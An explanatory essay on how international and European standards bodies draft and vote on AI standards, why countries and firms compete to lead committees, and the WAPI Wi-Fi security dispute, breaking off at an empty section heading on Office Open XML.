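# International standards bodies and industrial competition over AI rules

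## How does a committee's draft become a rule that AI companies follow?

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements for a product, a test or the way an organisation works. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and the symbols on car dashboards, for example. Since 2018 an international committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence, including ones on vocabulary, risk management and the testing of neural networks. Standards are voluntary, but laws, buyers and auditors refer to them, and a company that wants to sell under those laws or to those buyers then has to meet the standard or show that it does equally well by other means.

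This makes the drafting committees worth competing for, since a country or firm that shapes a standard can fit it to its existing products and practices. For decades most Western governments left standards work to industry. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) describes a marked shift, with China issuing a national standards strategy in 2021, the European Commission in 2022 and the United States in 2023. In their strategies, the Commission and the United States both refer to standards that reflect their own values. How much any of them can influence a standard depends on who may vote on a draft, at what stage, and on what gives the finished text its force.

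### Who votes in which body

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical technology) are based in Geneva. Each country joins and votes through one national body, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China or DIN for Germany. Some of these bodies are private associations, while SAC is part of the Chinese state administration. A national group of experts, called a mirror committee, decides how its country's body will vote.

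Information technology falls between ISO and IEC, so they share a committee for it, JTC 1. JTC 1 resolved to set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes its own standards and, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), is also tasked with guiding other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. A country joins either as a P-member, which takes part fully and must vote, or as an O-member, which observes and may comment. A P-member can abstain and keep its status, but if it misses a ballot, it gets a reminder and becomes an O-member unless it gives a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

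Europe has its own standards bodies. CEN, and CENELEC for electrical technology, are also made up of national bodies, from 34 countries including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Larger countries' votes count for more on important decisions. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and it writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. But in ETSI, the European telecoms institute, companies, public authorities and research institutes join directly and vote for themselves.

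Three other bodies matter to AI and to the earlier contests over telecoms. ITU-T is the standards arm of the United Nations' telecoms agency. Governments hold the formal vote there, and companies contribute as fee-paying members. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, where individuals vote on most standards and organisations on some. 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecoms bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks, and those bodies' member companies vote on them.

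### From proposal to publication

SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an example. It describes how to use formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof rather than trial runs, to assess whether a neural network keeps working when its inputs change. In Tokyo in October 2019, the committee agreed to put the idea to a ballot, and the standard came out in 2023. The stages below follow the current rules, the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO told its members in a circular that this edition would replace the older Directives and the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

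**Proposal.** A proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat (the national body that runs its administration) or one of a few other parties. The proposer names a project leader and preferably attaches a first draft. The P-members then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair decides to shorten the period. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and at least five of those in favour must promise to provide experts for the work, or four if the committee has sixteen P-members or fewer. A vote against counts only if the member gives a reason.

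At the working draft stage, experts in a working group write the text under a convenor. P-members appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and don't represent their country. The group proceeds by consensus, without a national ballot. The project editor for 24029-2 was a French expert, Arnault Ioualalen.

At the **committee draft** stage, the secretariat circulates the text to all participating (P) and observing (O) members for eight to sixteen weeks of comment. This is national bodies' main chance to change the content, and they normally comment without voting. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership also decides whether an objector counts as an important part. The objector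 can appeal but has no veto. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter. Under the new edition, the chair can skip the committee draft without a committee decision if the experts already agree.

In the **enquiry ballot**, every national body may vote, including those that never joined SC 42. They have twelve weeks to vote yes, vote no or abstain. A yes vote cannot depend on later changes, and a no vote must come with technical comments. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication.

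Otherwise the working group deals with the comments, and the revised text returns to all national bodies for a six-week **final ballot**. The thresholds are the same as at the enquiry stage. Comments submitted at this stage wait for the next revision, because nobody may change the technical content of a text that has passed.

Publication follows within six weeks. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final ballot after 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year. A project moving at the pace of 24029-2 would come close to the 36-month limit.

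Some documents can skip parts of the full process. A committee that cannot agree on an International Standard may publish a Technical Specification, which needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting and may still contain requirements. A Technical Report provides information but sets no requirements. A document already written by another organisation can go through a shorter "adoption process", which in October 2026 replaced the fast-track procedure and JTC 1's own route for outside specifications.

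### Counting a ballot

At both the enquiry and the final ballot, a draft has to pass two tests at once:

- at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour, and
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

Abstentions drop out of both counts, and so do votes against that lack technical comments.

Suppose 30 P-members vote on a draft and nobody else does. Twenty say yes and ten say no. Twenty out of 30 is exactly two-thirds, so the first test is met. But ten out of 30 is one-third, which breaks the one-quarter limit, and the draft fails. Now let 12 O-members vote yes as well. The first test is unchanged, since O-members play no part in it. The ten votes against are now ten out of 42, or 23.8%, and the draft passes. (Ten extra yes votes would have done, giving ten out of 40.)

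| P-members, yes–no | Others, yes–no | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–10 | 0–0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | fails |
| 20–10 | 12–0 | 66.7% | 23.8% | passes |
| 19–11 | 40–0 | 63.3% | 15.7% | fails |
| 28–2 | 0–8 | 93.3% | 26.3% | fails |
| 20–6, four more noes void | 0–0 | 76.9% | 23.1% | passes |

If only P-members vote, the two-thirds test has no effect, because a draft opposed by no more than a quarter of them has at least three-quarters in favour. The test matters only when outsiders also vote. Their votes can pass a draft that only two-thirds of P-members support, or defeat one that P-members support almost unanimously, as the fourth line shows, but they cannot pass a draft that more than a third of P-members oppose. In the last line, a draft that would have failed passes because four countries voted no without technical comments.

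SC 42 also drafts some texts in joint working groups with other committees. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) has explained to its members how votes on these drafts are counted under a 2026 resolution of ISO's technical management board. Only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds majority, so the choice of lead committee changes whose approval a draft needs. The partner committee's P-members do count towards the one-quarter limit on negative votes.

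### The European count

In CEN, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must also account for at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. A joint committee such as JTC 21 follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the item. These figures come from the *Internal Regulations, Part 2* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

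When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, the votes on it are counted twice. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this to an EU regulation of 2022. The first count includes all members, and the second includes only the national bodies of the European Economic Area, which here means the 27 EU states, Norway and Iceland. If the second count is positive, the standard passes regardless of the first. If only the first is positive, the technical board discusses the matter, and if there is no agreement, the members from the Economic Area decide by weighted vote. The United Kingdom and Türkiye, which together have almost a quarter of the population of CEN's member countries, therefore can't push a requested standard through or block it.

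Counting population as well as votes can let a small group of countries block a draft. If all 29 bodies from the European Economic Area vote on a requested standard under CEN's rules, and only Germany, France and Austria vote against it, the other 26 have 90% of the votes but only 64.7% of the population. That is just under the required 65%, so the draft fails that count. In an ISO ballot among the same countries, three votes against out of 29 would be well below the one-quarter limit.

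ISO members may adopt an international standard at home, but they don't have to. Once CEN or CENELEC has approved a European standard in the all-member count, however, every member must adopt it unaltered, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If the standard passed only in the European Economic Area's count, this duty applies to the Area's members and any others that voted yes. CEN has been shortening its procedure. The 2026 regulations give members eight weeks for the formal vote, and CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts that to four.

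European standards bodies look for suitable international work before drafting anything new. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out that the European committee JTC 21 can directly adopt standards from the international committee SC 42. A text voted on by China, the United States and all the other members may therefore become a European standard. Lewis and colleagues worry that this leaves weaker European interests, such as small firms and citizens' groups, with even less influence. European national bodies still vote on whether to adopt each standard.

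### How a voluntary text comes to bind

The widest route from draft to rule is trade law. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed. It may depart from them if they would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim. This duty applies only to governments that have decided to regulate, so companies cannot breach it. A government that wants an AI rule stricter than the ISO text must be ready to defend the difference if a trading partner complains. The agreement covers goods, and it is unsettled how far it applies to AI sold as an online service.

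The agreement also does not list approved standards bodies. A WTO committee has adopted six principles for deciding whether a standard is international, including transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. ISO and IEC present their Directives as the way they follow these principles, so keeping to their own voting rules helps support their claim that their standards are international.

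In the EU, the link between standards and law is much tighter. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. European Union (2012), the regulation on European standardisation, sets out the procedure. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonised standard, which is one that supports a particular law. The organisation drafts the standard and votes on it. The Commission then assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

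A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the law, but few have much reason to. Lewis and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems outside existing product laws assess their own compliance, except for remote biometric identification. For these providers, the standard is the only benchmark that comes with legal protection. Market surveillance authorities can still investigate afterwards and demand documents and even the system's code. If the standards bodies produce no standard, or an inadequate one, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

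The 2012 regulation's preamble says essential requirements should be precise enough that standards bodies will not misinterpret them. The AI Act's requirements are vaguer than that. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and in practice a committee is the first to decide what is appropriate for software that sorts job applicants.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bear on the dispute over how much the Commission controls that answer. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a disagreement between an Irish builder and its supplier of crushed stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court may therefore interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy standards, the Court found an overriding public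 interest in free access to harmonised standards, since people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. Standards bodies get part of their income from selling their documents. ISO and IEC have since brought a case, which Lewis and colleagues read as a sign that the present funding model is in doubt.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, has argued from these judgments that the drafting itself must meet the standards of law-making, with public minutes and public affiliations for the experts. The European Commission responded in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. It accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring", which it said involves, for AI, seven officials registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, progress reports every six months, and a review in February 2025 for which about a dozen officials read all the drafts. But it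 called standardisation a private, market-driven activity and denied having any power over technical content that satisfies the law. The Commission can therefore refuse a weak standard, and its observers can warn that it will, but it cannot write a better one inside the committee. When it replied, the AI standards were still in preparation and the Official Journal had listed none of them.

A standard can also become binding without legislation. A public authority can make it a condition of a tender, and a private customer can write it into a contract, so that failing to meet it is a breach. To prove that it meets the standard, a company often pays an auditor to certify it and shows the certificate to its customers. Someone who buys AI services for a hospital is unlikely to examine a supplier's risk management, but can easily ask for a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how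 an organisation manages its AI. If enough large buyers ask for one, even suppliers in countries with no AI law will follow the standard.

### What makes a standard strict

Whether all this makes AI safer depends on what the text demands. "Strictness" here means how much a standard demands that an outsider can check. Binding requirements, thresholds and tests that another laboratory can repeat make a standard strict. Advice and goals that each company sets for itself make it loose. Two invented clauses for a face-recognition gate mark the ends of the scale:

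- *Strict:* "The provider shall test the system on at least 10,000 image pairs selected as in Annex B, shall report the false-match rate for each age group, and shall not release a system for which any of these rates exceeds 0.1%."
- *Loose:* "The organisation should consider testing the system for errors and should aim for a level of accuracy appropriate to its objectives."

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the verb shows whether a clause is binding but not how strict it is. For example, the clause "The organisation shall define and document its criteria for acceptable risk" is binding, and an auditor can fail a company that has no such document. A company that has one passes, even if the limit it sets is very generous. Management system standards, which govern how an organisation runs its processes but not how well its product must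 perform, consist largely of clauses like this one.

The type of document matters too. Lewis and colleagues observe that ISO and IEC have tended to confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which contain no requirements to comply with.

A strict clause can also be a bad one. The images in Annex B might leave out the people the gate misreads most often, or the committee might have set the limit at 0.1% because every member's product already meets it.

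## What does a country or a company gain by leading a committee?

A company whose face-recognition gate already keeps every false-match rate below 0.1% would gain from a standard that set the limit at 0.1%. It would have nothing to change, while a rival at 0.3% would have to improve its product or give up the tenders that require the standard. Companies pay engineers to spend years working on a standard because of prospects like this. Countries gain mainly through their companies, though governments also want standards that fit their own laws.

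### What there is to win

A company can earn royalties when a standard requires a technique it has patented. ISO and IEC allow this in exceptional cases, if there are technical reasons for it. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, whoever proposes the technique must disclose any relevant patents they know of and ask the holder to state that it will negotiate licences worldwide on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Without that statement, the committee needs permission from the governing board of ISO or IEC to include the technique. A holder that has made the statement can hardly refuse to license its rivals, but everyone who follows the standard may have to pay a royalty, which the parties negotiate among themselves. Royalties were a large part of what companies fought over in 5G. They matter less for a standard on AI risk management, because a company can write a risk policy without using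 anyone's patent.

Lower compliance costs are a more common gain. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the example of the electrical plug. A single world plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets throughout many countries, so each country would prefer that the others switch. For AI, the cost comes more from changing records and routines. A company that already logs its tests in the form the standard requires pays almost nothing, while a competitor that uses another format has to rebuild its logs, retrain its staff and perhaps rerun old tests.

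The same company can also get its certificate sooner. Its experts have known the likely requirements since the first draft, perhaps three years before publication, so it can prepare for the audit while others wait for the final text. If hospitals start asking for the certificate in the first year, the company may for a time be one of very few that can bid.

Standards also determine who can enter a market. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard for skis at the request of Japan's young ski industry, after its committee had kept foreign makers out of the meetings. No foreign ski met the standard, and the stated justification was that Japanese snow was different. The association withdrew it after the US and European governments started a trade dispute, but by then the season's sales were nearly over. International standards can also open markets to companies that already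 meet them. Büthe and Mattli point out that large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base regulations on international standards, so US firms have to follow those standards to sell there.

Leading a committee also brings influence over definitions, a less visible gain. Lawmakers often borrow definitions, as the EU did when it took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD is not a standards committee, but lawmakers can use SC 42's vocabulary standard in the same way. Suppose a standard defines an AI system as software that learns from data. Any law that copied this definition would exclude a firm that sells credit scoring based on hand-written rules, without anyone having debated credit scoring.

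A company can get these benefits even if its own government does not lead. Barrett describes how an American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay its experts to represent all those countries as well as the United States. Leading also costs money. A national body that takes on a secretariat has to show it can staff it, and employers usually cover their experts' time and travel.

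### How leaders can steer a text

Whoever proposes a project gains influence before anyone votes, by writing its scope. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the scope can grow later only if the experts agree on it and two-thirds of the P-members voting confirm it. If a proposal covers the testing of image classifiers, a country that wants chatbots included has to win that support or start a project of its own. The proposer also suggests which working group should get the project, and discusses the milestones with the committee's leadership before the other members see the proposal form.

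Supplying the first draft is worth even more, because everyone else then has to argue for changes clause by clause, and any clause that nobody challenges stays as written. Büthe and Mattli explain that a committee also cannot reopen what it settled at an earlier stage unless the draft fails outright.

Convenors, who lead the drafting, can invite outside guests to up to two meetings. They also report inactive experts, whom ISO or IEC may then remove, and can propose skipping the committee draft. A committee chair can serve at most nine years, but a convenor can serve any number of three-year terms. According to ISO's explanation of the new rules, a convenor needs no ballot if nobody else stands.

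The secretariat sets the committee's agenda, prepares its drafts, writes its minutes and nominates its chair. ANSI, in New York, holds the secretariat of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42 (ISO/IEC 2024, title page). Resolutions by ISO's technical management board list ANSI's candidate as JTC 1's chair for 2027 to 2029 (ISO 2026). The new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but do not require it.

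The secretariat also has four weeks to compile the comments on a draft. Together with the chair and the project leader, it then proposes whether to hold a meeting, circulate a revised draft or go on to the enquiry ballot. Two P-members who object within eight weeks can force a meeting. The committee must respond to every comment but doesn't have to accept it.

Finally, a committee's leaders have some control over its schedule. The chair can lengthen the comment period on a committee draft or shorten the ballot on a proposal. Short deadlines favour countries whose experts already know the text over those that still have to translate it and consult their industry. A project normally lapses if it has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months, so opponents can end it by prolonging the argument.

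### What the neutrality rules forbid

The Directives require everyone who holds one of these offices to act "in a purely international capacity". The details differ by office.

| Office | Who chooses the holder | Term | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of a subcommittee | The secretariat nominates; two-thirds of the parent committee's P-members voting must approve | Up to six years, plus up to three | Taking a national position, serving as a national delegate in the committee, voting |
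| Secretariat of a subcommittee | The parent committee, or the technical management board if several countries offer | Until it withdraws or loses the post for persistent failure | Taking a national position as secretariat, departing from the Directives |
| Convenor | The committee | Up to three years, renewable without limit | Taking a national position |
| Project leader | The committee, which takes the proposer's nominee into account | Until publication | Taking a national position |
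| Project editor (optional) | The committee | No fixed term | Taking a national position, departing from the group's editing instructions |

The neutrality rules leave gaps. The national body that runs a secretariat must also participate actively in the committee, and it keeps its vote. One of its employees may have to circulate a ballot impartially while its mirror committee decides to vote against the draft. The rules also cover only national positions, not the positions of employers, though separate codes of conduct bind everyone who takes part.

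Enforcement is difficult because much of the steering would not break any rule. For example, a convenor could always put a rival's proposal last on the agenda, when half the experts have left, without missing a deadline. Members can appeal against decisions. The parent committee's P-members can also move a subcommittee's secretariat to another country by a majority of those voting, but only if the secretariat has persistently failed in its duties.

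### A game in which both sides want to agree

These levers matter most when several solutions would work and each country prefers its own. Suppose countries A and B document their AI tests differently. If both adopt A's method, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 2, because B has to change its practice. If both adopt B's method, the payoffs are reversed. If they use different methods, exporters have to document their tests twice and both countries get 0.

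| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff. Once both countries use the same method, neither gains by switching alone, so there are two stable outcomes. Both countries prefer either outcome to no agreement.

Without a committee, the two countries might still end up with different methods. Suppose each decides on its own whether to hold out for its own method. If A holds out with probability *p*, B can expect 2*p* from giving way and 3(1 − *p*) from holding out. These are equal when *p* is 3/5, and by symmetry B also holds out with probability 3/5. Their methods then match only 48% of the time, and each country gets 1.2 on average. With a committee, even the country that loses the argument gets 2.

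Now suppose A moves first by submitting a complete draft and committing its industry to it. B can follow and get 2, or refuse and get 0, so B follows and A gets 3. In this example, moving first is worth one point more than following.

Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game, and older textbooks call it the battle of the sexes. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls that Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had applied the idea to international communications in 1991, arguing that states there often want a common rule but disagree about which one, and that the distribution of power decides the outcome. Many of his colleagues instead saw cooperation between states as a problem of poor information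 and weak institutions. A powerful state can influence who takes part and who moves first, and it can change the payoffs. If A's home market is so large that using its own method alone is worth 2.5, A will refuse B's method, which is worth only 2, and B's best reply is to follow A.

The game is much simpler than a real committee. Its players choose once, but a committee settles dozens of clauses, so player A can concede on terminology in exchange for its test method.

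### Why early information and one voice matter

In *Setting International Standards* (2003) and the book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argue that a country's influence in ISO and IEC depends more on how it organises standards work at home than on state power. If state power mattered most, the United States and Europe should do about equally well, since their resources are similar. A company can influence a draft only if it hears about it early. Committees also try to accommodate each national body's objections, so a country loses credibility when its companies contradict one another.

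European countries usually have one national standards body, structured much like ISO. It passes news to companies and combines their wishes into one position, and CEN and CENELEC can then align the countries' positions. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete, partly because they depend on income from selling their own standards, and they offer information about international projects as a benefit of paid membership.

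To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel products. About a third replied, giving 1,385 responses.

| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
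| New proposals differ "often" or "very often" from the firm's practice | 21% | 9% |
| Know of a forthcoming standard by the enquiry stage | under 70% | 83% |
| Call (early) involvement important for influencing the text | 73% | 79% |
| Often ask the national standards body for help | 3% | 16% |

The finding most relevant to the first draft is that, even before negotiations began, proposals were closer to what European companies already did than to what American companies did. Büthe and Mattli also found that a European firm was almost 7 percentage points more likely to be "often" involved in international standards work than an American firm that was similar in exports, switching costs and other respects. Firm size made no difference once they had allowed for the other factors. Few European or American companies asked their governments to step in.

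The survey recorded what companies reported about their own influence, and nobody compared the answers with the texts. It is also more than twenty years old, did not include China and covered no software makers. But a comparison with finance supports the theory. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary for The Regulatory Review, Büthe and Mattli report that in accounting standards, American institutions are the ones that spread information early and combine interests well, and US interests tend to prevail. So Europe's advantage in product standards does not seem to come from being European or from its size.

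### Why competition can make a standard stricter or looser

Suppose two firms sell similar hiring software, and a draft standard includes an independent test for bias. Firm A already runs such a test, which costs it 1 per sale. Firm B does not, and the test would cost it 5 per sale. B will skip the test if it is optional, which gives it a cost advantage of 1, but A has an advantage of 4 if the test is mandatory. A will therefore argue for "shall" (mandatory) and B for "should" (optional), and both will give technical reasons.

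In a 1983 article, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy raising rivals' costs. They showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the market price rises by more. If A had not already been running the test, the rule would have cost it 1. If the price then rose by 3, A would still be 2 better off on each sale and B would be 2 worse off. A government whose law already requires the test has a similar motive, because an international requirement would make foreign competitors pay for the test as its own companies already do.

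If every firm in the working group would have to pay 5, none of them has a commercial reason to want a binding clause. They will prefer the word "should", or a clause that lets each organisation choose its own test. Job applicants might want something stricter, but Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards organisations. But if every firm in the group already meets the requirement and only newcomers would pay 5, the group may well agree on a strict text, which would keep newcomers out without making the drafters' own products any safer.

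When costs differ between countries, the voting rules probably favour the looser text. Countries whose companies would pay 5 can block a binding clause with just over a quarter of the votes. Countries on A's side could block a loose text in the same way, but that would deny their own companies a certificate they could get immediately.

*Global corporations and the governance of standards* (2018) describes a common view in economics that standards bring consumers substantial benefits as long as something prevents anti-competitive behaviour and capture by industry. For any one committee, the question is whether its rules are enough to prevent both.

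### The case that committees mostly solve shared problems

Some scholars think this account overstates rivalry. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli argued in 1999 that ISO and IEC experts treat a standard as a scientific problem with a best solution, and that their shared training makes them largely independent of states and employers. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, who wrote a history of standard setting, stress the public ambitions of the people involved. Many of the engineers who built these committees hoped that common standards would help reduce inequality, economic crises and the risk of war.

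On this view, consensus rules make it harder for a country to pursue its own aims. A no vote must come with technical comments, and the other countries will oppose a text that suits only one. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry 2024) reports that participants have often found their Chinese colleagues constructive. Chinese participants who tried to game the system had little success, because the process mostly weeded out weak proposals. Barrett cites a survey of American industry, commissioned by the US standards agency NIST, which concluded that China's growing activity in ISO and IEC had brought it very little additional effective influence. The companies' answers are more persuasive because they had no obvious reason to play down Chinese influence, although people who have spent years working in a system may be inclined to trust it.

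Rejecting weak proposals does not settle the argument, because a committee may still have to choose between two good ones. Loya and Boli's theory gives no reason to expect one country's method to be chosen, while Krasner's and Büthe and Mattli's theories do. The best evidence would therefore come from clauses for which independent tests find several solutions equally good. If the final text of those clauses regularly matches what the leading country's companies were already doing, leading the committee brings an advantage.

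The effect of leading a committee is hard to separate from the effect of expertise. Barrett finds that countries with more patents and scientific papers also hold more leadership posts in ISO and IEC, so a leading country's method may end up in the standard because its engineers know the subject best. Researchers could follow committees whose secretariat or convenor moves to another country while the experts stay the same. If the content of the drafts changes when the post moves, leadership has an effect of its own. Researchers could also check whether companies' positions on "shall" and "should" follow their own compliance costs.

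Barrett points out that measuring a country's influence would probably require data on votes or submissions, which ISO and IEC do not publish. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, concludes that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process. That is evidence against the view that standard-setting is purely technical, though committees with political motives can still write technically sound standards.

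## What did contests over Wi-Fi, document formats and 5G show about winning a standards vote?

ISO and IEC rarely let outsiders see how countries voted, but in a few bitter contests the losers protested publicly and the counts came out. Two of these contests, over the security of wireless networks and the file format of office documents, took place in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, long before SC 42 existed. The fight over 5G took place in 3GPP, where companies vote instead of countries.

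### WAPI and the security of Wi-Fi, 2003 to 2006

Wi-Fi products follow a family of IEEE standards called 802.11. Their first security method, WEP, used a 40-bit key that everyone on the network shared, and attackers could easily break it. In 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of companies and research institutes to develop a better one. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, counts 26 members, including Huawei and Lenovo. The group's method, WAPI, became a Chinese national standard in May 2003. IEEE was working on its own fix, 802.11i, but did not approve it until 2004.

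WAPI and 802.11i differ mainly in how a laptop and a wireless access point verify each other. In WAPI, both devices hold digital certificates, which a central server checks. In a typical office network under 802.11i, a server checks the laptop and then passes a key to the access point. Gao considers WAPI more advanced because it uses elliptic-curve cryptography, while IEEE's methods rely on symmetric ciphers. But WAPI also encrypts its traffic with a symmetric cipher, so this comparison does not show which method was safer.

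China first tried to establish WAPI without going through an international committee. On 26 November 2003, two government agencies banned the production, import and sale of wireless network products that did not comply with it, effective from 1 December. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to make their products through one of the eleven, many of which were their competitors.

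The agencies soon granted foreign companies a grace period until June 2004, which the companies used to organise. Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, feared that it would have to disclose its designs. Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips after facing royalty demands that, a Chinese official confirmed, were too high for it to accept. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers that the ban set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. The Chinese group replied that a country may set standards in its own market to protect its security. Its security concern was reasonable, since 802.11i was still not ready, but neither was China's substitute. By April only one company, Founder, had certified products, and two ministry officials said its access points did not work with existing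 Wi-Fi and cost too much to make.

In trade talks that month, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption, according to the US trade representative's office (USTR). Gao adds that the United States promised in return to relax some export restrictions and support China's wish for "market economy status" in the World Trade Organization.

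China submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC in July 2004, and the two sides fought over procedure for more than a year. Three of China's five experts missed a meeting in Orlando that November because the United States had refused them visas. In Frankfurt the following February, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO then arranged for its members to consider both WAPI and 802.11i, which entered parallel fast-track ballots in October 2005. In a fast-track ballot, countries vote on a finished document drafted outside the committee.

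Both sides campaigned. IEEE wrote to the voting countries, saying that 802.11i was complete, open to anyone, compatible with existing Wi-Fi devices and already supported by more than 200 million devices. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) also gave national bodies ready-made comments to attach to a vote against WAPI, such as the objection that WAPI's certificate format fell outside the scope of a Wi-Fi standard. Such a template is valuable because national bodies are expected to give technical reasons for every no vote, and a small one may have nobody who could write them.

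The ballots closed on 7 March 2006. According to Gao, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI and 24 of 31 for 802.11i. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006), a news item on the website of China's education network, gives the same numbers of votes in favour. InformationWeek reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. The 86% would fit 24 out of 28, if three countries abstained, but the 22% does not fit 8 out of 30 and may cover only the P-members. On either count, WAPI fell far short of two-thirds.

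Some voters objected in comments that a fairly closed group had developed WAPI, that parts of the technology remained undisclosed, and that it seemed incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. An encryption method that outsiders cannot inspect might contain a back door. China declassified the cipher only in January 2006, three months into the ballot. New Zealand's standards body voted for 802.11i but thought that elements of WAPI could be valuable additions to later standards. Some members also complained of intense lobbying.

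China's standards body appealed twice, accusing IEEE of unethical conduct. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reported that the group behind WAPI claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled voters, and that it blamed Intel's dominance of the process. The appeals failed, and ISO and IEC published 802.11i in July 2006. Salon (2006) later quoted the political scientist Scott Kennedy on China's "overwhelming record of failure in standards development to date".

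The lobbying and visa refusals may have lost WAPI some votes, but probably not the dozen or so it needed. Most countries already had millions of Wi-Fi devices and little to gain from an incompatible method. In the coordination game between countries A and B, this is the case where almost everyone has adopted A's method before B proposes its own.

China proposed WAPI again in 2009, and the project passed its first ballot with offers of experts from China, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Kenya. The Czech and Kenyan bodies then took no part in resolving the comments, and China withdrew the text in late 2011. WAPI did better within China, where regulators began in 2009 to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported it, and Apple added it to the iPhone. Few people have ever used WAPI, but the approval rule led foreign companies to build it into their products, which no international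 vote had done.

The argument in the committee also continued. The address on *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session* (Nikolich, 2017) indicates that IEEE's networking chair wrote to China's mirror committee for this work through an expert at IWNCOMM, the company WAPI came from. By 2022 the same expert was convenor of the JTC 1 working group that receives Wi-Fi standards. That year China's national body again objected to the security of 802.11, this time in the final ballot on a new edition. It wanted the access point to have its own identity, so that the access point and the laptop could authenticate each other directly, as in WAPI. It also asked for a delay because a researcher had found design flaws affecting all protected Wi-Fi networks since 1997.

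In *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response* (Stanley, 2022), IEEE's engineers replied that 802.11 already allowed direct authentication and that they had dealt with the flaws, partly in a draft of the next revision. They rejected most of the comments but accepted one about a lost message that can leave the two devices out of sync. The convenor's post gave China little control over the 802.11 text, because IEEE's engineers had written it outside JTC 1 and then sent it there for adoption.

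### Office Open XML, 2007 to 2008

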